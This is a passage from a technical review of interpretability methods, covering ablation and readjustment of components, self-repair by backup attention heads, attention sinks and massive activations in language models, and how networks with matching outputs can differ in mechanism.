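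Ablation also exaggerated how much the need for distant context grows with task difficulty. When Tian removed a smaller group of blocks, the share of above-chance accuracy that survived fell from 0.79 on the easiest task to 0.28 on the hardest. But networks trained without those blocks kept 0.97 on the easiest task and 0.90 on the hardest.

The trained network did rely on those blocks, but not everything that disappeared should be attributed to their long reach. Tian recommends repeating the comparison with normalisation at each position separately, which takes one more training run. If the conclusion changes, the original result was partly due to the normalisation.

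A component may also matter for many behaviours besides the one under study. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the attention heads and MLPs that seemed most important for each of six tasks in five language models. On most tasks, ablating these components did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and type. But ablating the components chosen for a different task did almost as much damage. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one selection method and 5.4 with another. The sets for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs. So if removing a component greatly damages performance on arithmetic, that doesn't show that the component does arithmetic, unless removing it damages other tasks less.

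### Other parts that make up for the loss

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later components may offset its removal within the same run. Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small in 2022. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between whole layers of a larger language model and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda later concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single cause.

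*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the task with Mary and John. Three heads in GPT-2 Small help to write the correct name to the output. With all three intact, the correct name's score exceeds the other name's by 2.57. Removing them reduces this margin only to 2.29, so they look almost unimportant. But when they are removed, eight backup heads raise their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing each alone.

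Backup heads are hard to find by testing one head at a time. Suppose a network gives the right answer if either head $a$ or head $b$ works. Removing $b$ alone doesn't change the answer, so this test can't distinguish $b$ from a head that plays no part in the task. The difference appears only after removing $a$, because removing $b$ then stops the network from giving the right answer.

Gong and colleagues turn this into a score. They ablate each candidate head $u$ once in the intact network and once after removing the main heads $S$, and subtract:

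$$\text{score}(u)=\mathcal{E}(u\text{ removed after }S)-\mathcal{E}(u\text{ removed alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared change in the output scores, weighted by the probabilities that the intact model gave to each token. A high score means the head became more important once the main heads were missing.

The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best method that examined only the intact network did so 66.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing. Only 8 of the 141 candidates are known backups, so even a ranking this good puts some other heads near the top.

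To test whether the backups cause the repair, the researchers removed the main heads and held the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads therefore lowers the margin by about 0.85 without this repair, compared with 0.28 with it. Freezing the eight heads with the highest scores had a larger effect, a loss of 0.90. The evidence outside this task is weaker. The score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests involving four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

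### Does the network react to damage?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the backups are always responding to the main component, rather than switching on when something breaks as the word "repair" suggests, and that ablation only reveals this response. They compared pairs of true and false statements that differ in one fact, and varied how far they disturbed the few neurons that carry most of the model's verdict.

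Let $m$ be the average of such a neuron's activations on the two statements, and let $\Delta$ be its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. Setting the neuron to the value $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, $m=4$ and $\Delta=-4$. Leaving the neuron at 6 gives $\lambda=1$, setting it to 4 gives 0, and swapping in the partner's value of 2 gives −1. Zero ablation gives −2, so it pushes the signal twice as far in the opposite direction as the swap does.

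The same substitute can disturb one pair mildly and another severely. If the activations are 5 and 4 instead, zero ablation gives a dose of −9. Mean ablation has the same problem. If the average over the whole dataset is 4, it removes the signal from the first pair but completely reverses it in the second. An ordinary ablation experiment mixes these doses without measuring them.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later neuron or other small part $r$ supported the correct verdict at each dose. Most followed a straight line:

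$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the part's contribution increases as the main signal weakens. For example, with $\text{own}_r=0.2$ and $\gamma_r=-0.5$, its contribution is −0.3 in the intact network, 0.2 when the main signal is gone and 0.7 when the signal is reversed. The same rule produces all three values, but someone who measured only before and after an ablation might think that the part had started compensating for the loss.

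In four language models, 68 of 81 tested parts had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that the experiment could test followed the rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

These results make a constant response more plausible than a switch, at least within the tested range. They also fit the backup heads in GPT-2, which already contributed 0.57 in the intact network and contributed more as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads. But the rule holds only for doses between 1 and −1, and many zero ablations fall outside that range. Ahmad and colleagues also studied mainly one true-or-false task, with parts chosen because their weights favoured or suppressed words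 such as "true" and "wrong", so their results don't show that all self-repair works this way.

Whichever account is right, readjustment won't correct the underestimate. If the backups already cover most of the loss, more training can only help them cover the rest. The removal effect and the residual effect will both be small, even though the original network normally used the main heads. Researchers have to hold the backups fixed to see that it used them.

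### Information that survives deletion

Ablation can also fail to remove the information it targets. *Refit the Probe* tested for this by deleting the direction that a probe (a simple classifier trained on internal states) used to read a variable, then training a new probe. In one small network that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, the old probe was 98.7% accurate before the deletion and the new probe was 98.8% accurate after it.

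The study then removed the information more thoroughly. It trained a probe, deleted the probe's direction, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than chance or it had deleted 100 directions. It tested this on the odd-or-even task and on another that required the network to track a changing arrangement of three items. Deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, but deleting the full set removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network type. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%.

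The small effects of deleting one direction had therefore been misleading, and large effects can mislead too. On a task that involved counting open brackets, deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe could still read the count perfectly. Accuracy fell because the deletion disturbed the form of the count that the network used.

Even the more thorough deletion removes only what a linear probe can read, and a network may also store information in a nonlinear form. In larger pretrained models, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 attempts before the researcher ran out of directions to delete. One small network still solved the odd-or-even task perfectly well after the deletion had left new probes close to chance, so the readable copy at that layer wasn't necessary for that network.

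Suppose an internal state stores the same variable $y$ twice, as $(y,y)$, and the next layer reads only the first copy. Setting that copy to zero destroys the output, but readjusting two weights so that the next layer reads the second copy restores the output exactly. Ablation and readjustment therefore give different results here, and both are correct.

### Substitutes that training builds

In the example with two copies, the readjusted network uses information that already exists in the right form. Longer training may instead build a substitute, as may have happened in the language models that relearned deleted concepts. In that case, we can infer little from a small residual effect about what the original component did.

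Researchers met the same problem when testing methods that rank a model's inputs by importance. Hooker and colleagues' 2019 test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the inputs that a method ranks highest, retrains the model without them and measures the loss of accuracy. Retraining avoids the objection that the original model failed only because the altered inputs differed from its training data. According to Tian, retraining also overturned the previous ranking of the methods.

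ROAR removes a source of error, but it also changes the question. Suppose two inputs always have the same value and the original model uses only the first. A method that correctly identifies the first input will do badly on ROAR, because a retrained model can use the second with no loss of accuracy. A poor ROAR score therefore doesn't prove that the method was wrong about the original model, since the same information may have been available in another input.

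Liu and colleagues showed in 2019 that a pruned architecture trained from scratch can match one fine-tuned from its trained weights. The success of a pruned and fine-tuned network may therefore depend little on what the original network had learned. The same could be true of an idealised variant if its fine-tuning is long and every parameter can change.

Researchers can judge this risk by letting the network readjust very little at first, then gradually more. If one constant restores the output, as in optimal ablation, the network had almost no room to build a substitute. The risk is much greater if the output recovers only after researchers train every parameter for a long time, as with GPT-2's LayerNorm. A residual effect is therefore easier to interpret when researchers report which parameters could change and how quickly the error fell.

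### Reading the two effects together

The difference between the removal effect and the residual effect depends on how much each network gains from the extra training. Let $G_v$ be the reduction in the variant's error and $G_c$ the reduction in the fine-tuning control's error. The definitions then give

$$\text{residual effect}=\text{removal effect}+G_c-G_v.$$

For the three layers that Garcia removed from Qwen3-8B, this gives $3.3+6.2-7.8=1.7$ points of perplexity.

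By the same formula, a small removal effect can come with a large residual effect when the control gains much more from training than the variant does. The component may help the network learn from the new data, even though removing it had little effect before this training. Poor training settings could also have limited the variant's improvement. If the error measures distance from the target's own outputs, the control cannot improve, so a residual effect larger than the removal effect means that training made the variant worse.

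Ablation is the more direct test of what the existing network relies on, because it leaves the learned parameters unchanged. If holding a head's output at its best constant value ruins a behaviour, but doing the same to similar heads does not, then the trained network relied on variation in that head's output. A readjusted variant that produces the behaviour without the head doesn't contradict this, because its other parameters have changed.

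The table shows what each combination of the two effects supports, with their size judged against the stated tolerance and the variation between runs:

| Removal effect | Residual effect | What the results support | Other explanations to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The trained network relies on the component, and this readjustment did not replace it | The ablation removed something else too, or the training was too short or too restricted |
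| Large | Small | The trained network is sensitive to the removal, but a nearby network can do without the component | The component supplied little more than a constant, or training built a substitute |
| Small | Small | The behaviour can continue without the component, with or without readjustment | Self-repair hid the component's normal role, or the information remained elsewhere |
| Small | Large | The control gained more from the extra training than the variant did | The component helps with further learning, or the variant's training went badly |

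## What do variants trained from scratch show about attention sinks?

Ablation and readjustment start from a trained network. Researchers have instead studied attention sinks and massive activations, two odd features of language models, by changing the architecture and training new models from random weights. These models show that either feature can occur largely without the other. They don't show why standard models learn both, because changing the architecture before training can change everything the model learns.

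### Sinks and massive activations

An attention head gives each position a set of positive weights that add up to 1. The weights cover only the current and earlier tokens, because a rule called the causal mask blocks attention to later ones. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the weight from many positions regardless of its meaning.

Massive activations are extreme values in a few channels (entries) of a few tokens' residual stream vectors. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks (a block is an attention layer or an MLP) add these values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and a few late blocks cancel them. In these models, more than 98% of tokens in the vocabulary produce massive activations when they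 come first in a text.

Attention sinks and massive activations tend to appear on the same tokens, which suggested a common cause. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) attributed sinks to massive activations. Whether the two are linked also matters to engineers, because extreme values make it harder to store a model's numbers at low precision.

Pre-normalisation offers a possible link. Most current language models use it, and each block then updates a token's vector $h$ as follows:

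$$h_{i+1}=h_i+F_i(\text{RMSNorm}(h_i)),\qquad \text{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

An extreme value stays in the residual stream until a later block cancels it, because the normalisation doesn't change the stream itself. Normalising a vector that contains such a value shrinks all its other entries. For example, RMSNorm turns (1000, 2, −1, 3) into about (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006) and (1000, −3, 2, 1) into about (2, −0.006, 0.004, 0.002). The next block therefore receives almost the same input for both tokens, and an attention head can learn to give this nearly constant vector a high weight from almost any position.

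### Training the variants

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one group of settings at a time. They say standard training used 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, come to 10 billion. They compared the models by perplexity, largest activation and sink ratio, which is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token sequence receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

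| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard pre-normalisation) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| A gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
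| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The three changes to normalisation reduced the largest activation by 86% to 98% without worsening perplexity, but sinks remained common. Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm to each block's output, which limits how much any block can add to the stream. Dynamic Tanh keeps one extreme value from shrinking the others. The model trained with Dynamic Tanh still used the first token as a sink, though Sun and colleagues did not work out how.

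They conclude that pre-normalisation is the design choice that lets the two features occur together, because it allows extreme values to build up and then turns them into a nearly constant input. The variants show that changing the normalisation can separate the two features, but none of them uses the main alternative, post-normalisation, which is the original transformer's arrangement and normalises the stream itself after every addition.

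Sun and colleagues report one figure per setting, without a spread across seeds, so small differences mean little. Changing only the learning rate moved the sink ratio between 18.6% and 51.5%, so the gap between 46.0% and 44.7% is negligible. The same change moved the largest activation only between 1,447 and 3,818, so the fall to 92 is much stronger evidence of a real effect.

### Suppressing sinks

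Attention weights must add up to 1 even when a head has nothing useful to copy. A sink lets the head copy little in that case. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, putting 90% of the weight on it reduces what the head copies from other tokens to about a tenth.

A gate can do the same thing directly:

$$\tilde y_t=\text{sigmoid}(W_g x_t)\odot y_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the head's output at position $t$, $x_t$ is the vector the gate is computed from, and the sigmoid function keeps each gate value between 0 and 1. A gate value of 0.1 reduces the output to a tenth of its size without a sink.

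When Sun and colleagues used a gate for each channel or head, sinks almost disappeared and perplexity hardly changed. The gate had to respond to the current context. With learned gates that were the same for every input, the sink ratio stayed above 41%, and gates based only on position did no better. These results support the researchers' view that sinks act as a makeshift gate. The technique came from earlier work and is already used in the production model Qwen3-Next, according to Kim, Shin and Park (2026) in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*.

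In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) studies a task in which a model must output the average of all the preceding tokens' vectors when a trigger token appears, and zero otherwise. Ran-Milo proves that ordinary attention needs a sink to do this, while attention whose weights needn't add up to 1 does not. The gated models are consistent with this proof because a gate is another way to output zero.

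Gates for each channel or head suppress both sinks and massive activations, but changing the training objective can reduce sinks without reducing massive activations. When Sun and colleagues computed the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% while the largest activation grew tenfold, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. They conclude that sinks mainly help models predict from short contexts, by letting some heads ignore distant tokens.

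This model may have stronger sinks in longer texts than the result shows. Sun and colleagues say they always measured the sink ratio on 64-token sequences, so they tested the model at positions where training had never required a prediction.

### The gradient-sink objection

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen and Yao, 2026) was published in the same month as the study by Sun and colleagues. Chen and Yao object that separating the two features by changing the architecture doesn't explain why standard models learn them together. They also ask why training would produce massive activations at all, since normalisation makes a vector's direction matter much more than its length.

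Their answer concerns backpropagation, the calculation that works backwards from the loss to find how each internal value should change. A head's output at position $t$ is $y_t=\sum_j a_{tj}v_j$, where $a_{tj}$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is that token's value vector. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y_t$, the gradient that reaches the first token's value is

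$$\nabla_{v_1}\mathcal{L}=\sum_t a_{t1}\,g_t.$$

If 100 positions all have the same gradient $g$ and each gives the first token half of its attention, that token's value receives a gradient of $50g$. A token that gets 1% of the attention from each position receives $g$. Chen and Yao call this concentration a gradient sink. Real gradients differ between positions and partly cancel, but Chen and Yao prove that the expected squared length of the first token's gradient is at least $M^2\|\mu\|^2$, where $M$ is the total attention it receives and $\mu$ is the mean gradient.

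RMSNorm can weaken this gradient on its way back to the residual stream. It multiplies the gradient's length by at most $\max|\gamma|/\text{rms}(x)$, where $\gamma$ contains the learned scales and $\text{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the incoming vector's entries. Making the vector 100 times as long lowers this limit by a factor of 100. On this account, sinks create the gradient pressure and massive activations develop in response, which reverses the earlier view that massive activations cause sinks.

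Chen and Yao trained models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters and examined checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. The gradients for keys, and especially for values, were much larger at the first token than elsewhere. The gradient for the first token's query was zero, because that token can attend only to itself whatever its query is. RMSNorm weakened gradients almost in proportion to the length of its input vector, as the theory predicts.

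They then tested whether reducing the gradient pressure would reduce massive activations. Their modification, V-scale, shrinks each value vector before the head combines them:

$$\hat v=\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2+C}\,v$$

Each head learns a positive number $C$ that determines which value vectors shrink most. A vector with squared length $C/9$ shrinks to a tenth of its length, while one with squared length $9C$ keeps nine-tenths. Gradients passing back to short vectors shrink too. Sink tokens tend to have short value vectors, so V-scale mostly affects those tokens. Models trained from scratch with V-scale kept strong sinks, but the first token's activations were clearly smaller. Their validation loss was slightly lower than that of the standard models.

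The result matches the prediction, but V-scale alters the values that heads copy as well as the gradients. A cleaner test would reduce only the gradients and leave the model's outputs unchanged, which training software can do. V-scale is also an architectural change, so the success of these models doesn't by itself explain what happened in the standard ones. Checkpoints from standard models provide more direct evidence about that. Chen and Yao acknowledge that they explain why massive activations are useful once gradient sinks exist, but not fully how training produces either.

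The model that Sun and colleagues trained only on long contexts poses a problem for this theory. If massive activations are a response to sinks, weaker sinks should lead to smaller activations, but this model had weaker sinks and its largest activation grew tenfold. The model may have had strong sinks at the later positions, which supplied all its gradients, and the 64-token test may have missed them. Measuring attention and gradients at those positions would help settle this.

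Gated models fit the theory better, since they have few sinks and small activations. Kim and colleagues show that a gate also weakens the gradients that reach the first token's value. They found that models without gates developed both first-token attention and unusually large first-token vectors during training, and that both were much weaker in gated models.

### Controlling how tokens mix

Massive activations may also be useful in the model's ordinary operation, apart from any effect on gradients. Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing can make their vectors hard to tell apart. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) argues that sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, because attention that goes to the sink can't go to them, and that massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens.

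The main evidence in the paper's abstract is that removing the sink token's value vector could bring the sinks back even when massive activations were completely suppressed. A token without a value vector adds nothing to other tokens, however much attention it receives. This suggests that sinks depend less on massive activations than on the sink token contributing little to other tokens.

The theory is also meant to explain how gates can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. Sun and colleagues found a similar result with one gate per token, which left a sink ratio of 31.2%. Their gates for each head or channel removed nearly all the sinks, so whether sinks survive seems to depend on the kind of gate.

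### Causal masking or positional encoding?

The first position has two built-in differences from the others. It has its own positional encoding, which tells the model where a token is, and the causal mask forces it to attend only to itself. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) intervened in five trained models, without retraining them, to find out which difference matters.

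All five use RoPE (rotary position embedding), which marks positions by rotating queries and keys. In one experiment, the researchers gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. In another, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. They left out the special token that some models place at the start of every text, because it can attract a sink even when it is moved. The table shows the percentage of heads in which the token was a sink:

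| Model | First token, normally | First token, new rotation | 16th token, normally | 16th token, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.1 | 92.7 | 0.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.2 | 91.3 | 0.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 0.0 | 50.9 |
| Pythia 1B | 73.4 | 75.5 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.4 | 15.3 | 3.7 | 15.1 |

Changing the rotation made little difference in four of the models and increased sinks in Mistral, where they had been rare. Forcing the 16th token to attend to itself created sinks in all five models, and doing this only in the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect.

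Kiya and colleagues suggest that the important condition for massive activations is that a token receives its own value vector unmixed with any other, as happens when it attends only to itself. They tested this with texts that repeat a single token, where all the value vectors are the same and mixing them changes nothing. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations appeared at every position, although no token was a sink. This separates massive activations from sinks in a trained model without changing its architecture. Related tests, with one different token inserted near the start, supported the explanation in three models but gave weaker and less consistent results in Mistral and Pythia.

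The title overstates what these experiments can establish. Kiya and colleagues changed only the first token's key, and they acknowledge that they have not rigorously excluded a role for RoPE. GPT-2 uses a different positional encoding, which does contribute to its sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink to a learned query bias, the first MLP's transformation of the positional encoding, and the structure of the weights that produce keys. Disrupting any of these three weakens, removes or moves the sink. Yet each of the three is absent from some other models that still have sinks.

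### What an architecture permits and what a network uses

The MLPs in the study by Sun and colleagues show how evidence from a trained network and from retraining can differ. In Llama 2 7B, a type of MLP called SwiGLU creates the massive activations, and the researchers could identify the weights responsible. But models trained with other designs developed massive activations too:

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
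|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GELU, an older MLP design | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| A single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention layers in place of all MLPs | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

The models with linear layers or only attention built up their largest values over several layers. So a transformer can develop massive activations without SwiGLU layers, even though Llama 2 uses those layers to create them. Someone who studied only the retrained models might wrongly conclude that SwiGLU is unimportant in Llama 2.

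For the same reason, the model with Dynamic Tanh can't establish whether Llama's sinks depend on its massive activations. It shows that a transformer can learn sinks with much smaller activations. To find out, researchers have to intervene in Llama itself, and it is difficult to do this without changing something else. Reducing only the extreme values changes the direction of the vector as well as its length, so the next block receives a different input.

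Full retraining is good evidence about what an architecture permits, but sink ratios and activation sizes are harder to compare between variants because they also depend on training length. When Sun and colleagues doubled the standard model's training budget, its sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3% and its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. A variant might therefore have smaller activations partly because it learns at a different pace. Comparing the models at several points in training would help to check this.

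To explain why standard models learn both attention sinks and massive activations, researchers need to study those models during training. If sinks form first, researchers could copy a checkpoint from before massive activations appear and continue training both copies, reducing the first token's gradients in only one. Chen and Yao's theory predicts that the copy with reduced gradients would develop smaller activations. Both copies would start with the same weights and architecture, so the comparison would avoid the main problem with training a different model from scratch.

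## Can two networks match in output and differ in mechanism?

Two networks can give the same outputs on every test input but compute them in different ways, which researchers call degeneracy. This is a problem for idealised variants, because readjustment selects for any parameters that reproduce the target's outputs, whether or not they preserve its method. But networks that look different can also compute in the same way, and some tasks can be solved in fewer ways than others.

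### Differences that change nothing

Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what a network computes, as long as each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. Which other changes preserve the output depends on the neurons' activation function. A $\tanh$ neuron with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $a$ contributes $a\tanh(wx)$ to the next layer. Since $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of both weights gives the same contribution. A layer of ten such neurons therefore has $10!\times2^{10}$, or about 3.7 billion, weight settings that compute the same function.

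Many networks use ReLU instead, which outputs $\max(0,z)$. We can double a ReLU neuron's incoming weight and halve its outgoing one without changing the network's output, because $3\max(0,2x)=1.5\max(0,4x)$. With either function, we can also split a neuron into copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original's, so a wide network can produce the same outputs as a narrow one.

Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, catalogue these equivalences and use them to recover a network's weights from its outputs. They train several wider networks to imitate the original, then keep the neurons that recur across the imitators. This works because, in networks with one hidden layer, an imitator can match the original perfectly only if it contains all of the original's neurons, up to changes of sign or scale. Imitators of the same width as the original got stuck with large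 errors, while those four times as wide reliably came close to zero error.

A perfect match can therefore reveal the original's mechanism only if both networks have the same kind of architecture. Martinelli and colleagues allow no change in architecture and no increase in error, because either might let the imitator approximate the original well without sharing its weights. An idealised variant meets neither condition, because it deliberately changes the architecture and matches the original only within a tolerance.

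### One task, several solutions

Networks that do have the same architecture can still find different solutions if they need to match on only some inputs or at some moments. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyse a very simple case with two neurons. At each step, the network multiplies its state by a matrix $W$. It starts at (1, 0) and must reach (0, 1) after two steps. One solution is

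$$W=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns the state by 45° each time. The matrix $-W$ turns it by 225° and works too, because two such turns make a full circle plus 90°.

| Step | State with $W$ | State with $-W$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |

Reordering the neurons or reversing their signs can't turn one solution into the other. We can't average them either, because $W$ and $-W$ average to zero, which sends every state to (0, 0). Someone who looked only at step 2 would think the networks were identical.

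Turner and colleagues also trained 10,000 two-neuron networks with a $\tanh$ function from random starting weights. All had to reach a given state at a given time, and they did so in qualitatively different ways. Some settled near the required state, some kept circling past it, and others passed through it once on the way to zero.

The same thing happened in larger networks. In one task, a network receives a "Ready" pulse and then a "Set" pulse 20 to 50 steps later. It must wait the same length of time again before producing a "Go" pulse. Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks on this task, differing in design only in size, from 20 to 50 neurons. Some networks timed both intervals by moving along the same path through their internal states, with the Set pulse sending them back to an earlier point on it. Others used a separate path for each interval.

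The networks' methods gave the same answers on the training intervals but often different answers on longer intervals. In a network that uses one path for both intervals, a late Set pulse may arrive after the state has reached the end of the path and triggered Go. Four types of solution accounted for 93% of the networks.

Networks that solve the original task in the same way can still differ on new inputs. The two most common solution types behaved similarly during the training intervals and differed only after the Go pulse. A classifier that used activity from the training intervals predicted solution types better than chance, but mixed up these two.

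The amount of variety also depends on the task. On a fourth task, which requires a network to add up evidence from whichever source is currently relevant, Turner and colleagues found differences of degree but not of kind. They suggest that such tasks allow less variety because the network must produce a meaningful output at every moment instead of only at the end.

### How to measure degeneracy

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks to find out what affects how much the networks vary. The tasks were remembering the last signal on each of several channels (the flip-flop task), producing a sine wave of a given frequency, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking position from speed and direction. For each setting, they trained 50 networks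 from different random weights and stopped when the error fell to roughly the same level. They then measured how much the networks differed at three levels.

To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay, recorded each network's error, and took the standard deviation of these errors across networks. This measure can miss disagreements because it compares the size of the errors, not the outputs. If the right answer is 0, a network that always outputs 1 and another that always outputs −1 have the same squared error but never agree.

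For internal dynamics, they fitted a matrix to each network's activity that predicts the next state from recent ones. They then compared these matrices in pairs, after rotating or reflecting one to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$d_{\text{dynamics}}=\min_C\|A_1-CA_2C^{-1}\|$$

Here $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two matrices, $C$ is a rotation or reflection, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the two-neuron example, the matrices are $W$ and $-W$, and the distance between them is 2. The distance between a network and a reordered copy of itself is 0.

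For weights, they compared the matrices of connections between neurons and allowed only reordering:

$$d_{\text{weights}}=\min_P\|W_1-P^{\top}W_2P\|$$

The matrix $P$ reorders the second network's neurons to remove differences that come only from their order. The measure can still count two equivalent networks as different, because the networks use $\tanh$ and reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

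Huang and colleagues also measured these distances where there was no real difference. Distances between two samples of activity from the same network averaged about a tenth of those between networks. The weight distance between a network and a copy with its neurons reordered was 0, as it should be.

### What makes solutions more alike

The results varied by level. "Feature learning" in the table is how much a network changes its internal features during training instead of using the random ones it started with.

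| Change | Internal dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Further apart | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Further apart | Further apart |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties that simplify the weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder mainly by adding channels, so that a network had to solve several copies of the problem at once. For the comparison of two pulses, they also tried a longer delay and an extra question about the size of the difference, and got the same result. The findings on dynamics and behaviour support what the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle. The idea is that fewer mechanisms can solve a harder task, so networks that succeed at it should be more alike.

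The weights moved apart at the same time, probably because harder tasks require more feature learning. Learning new features moves networks' weights further from their different starting points, whereas the weights can stay nearly unchanged in networks that rely on their initial features. Since two networks can have similar dynamics despite very different weights, a large distance between a variant's weights and the target's doesn't prove that their mechanisms differ.

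Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on the training task but made their errors on longer trials more varied, perhaps because the networks fitted the training task too closely. Networks can therefore have similar internal dynamics on familiar inputs and still produce different outputs on unfamiliar ones.

The effects of network size and penalties on weights are harder to interpret. Larger networks usually do less feature learning, so Huang and colleagues held its strength constant when they varied size. But to compare networks of different sizes, they divided the weight distance by the number of connections. If the number of neurons doubles and the typical difference between corresponding weights stays the same, the undivided distance doubles but the number of connections quadruples, so the reported distance halves even though the weights are no more alike. One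 of the penalties also pushes weights towards zero, which by itself reduces the distance. The other two measures also fell, and they don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the solutions became more alike.

Even the results for internal dynamics depend on the definition of similarity. When Huang and colleagues compared the networks' states but ignored how one state leads to the next, the four changes no longer had consistent effects.

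### The same rhythm from different circuits

Neuroscientists had already found degeneracy in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of nerve cells that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder used computer models of this circuit to show that very different conductances can produce the same rhythm. A conductance measures how easily current flows through one type of ion channel in a cell, or through a synapse between cells.

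This is possible because conductances can offset one another. A later study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025), describes a random change that lowered the sodium conductance in two cells. One cell stopped firing because its potassium conductance had risen. The other kept firing because its potassium conductance had fallen further than its sodium conductance.

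Fournier and colleagues built 100 models of the circuit, each with 27 conductances inside three cells and 7 in the synapses between them. A search algorithm adjusted the conductances until each model produced a normal rhythm. The resulting values varied widely between models, although the rhythms were similar. The researchers then changed the conductances at random, by up to 100%, and recorded how often the rhythm survived.

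Models that behaved alike often responded differently to the same changes. In one test, the researchers varied the strengths of two synapses from zero to twice their normal values. The rhythm survived in 62% of the combinations of strengths in one model and 88% in another. Someone who studied only the second model would have underestimated how easily changes to these synapses can disrupt the rhythm.

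In all 100 models, changes inside the cells disrupted the rhythm more than changes to the synapses. This may be partly because the cells had 27 conductances to change and the synapses had only 7. In two models, however, the pattern also held when the researchers changed only two conductances at a time. The pairs inside the cells were always sodium and potassium, the two largest conductances, so this comparison may not be quite fair either.

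Building several idealised variants that all match the target would help in a similar way, because a conclusion that holds in only one of them may be an accident of how that variant was readjusted.

### Replacing a network piece by piece

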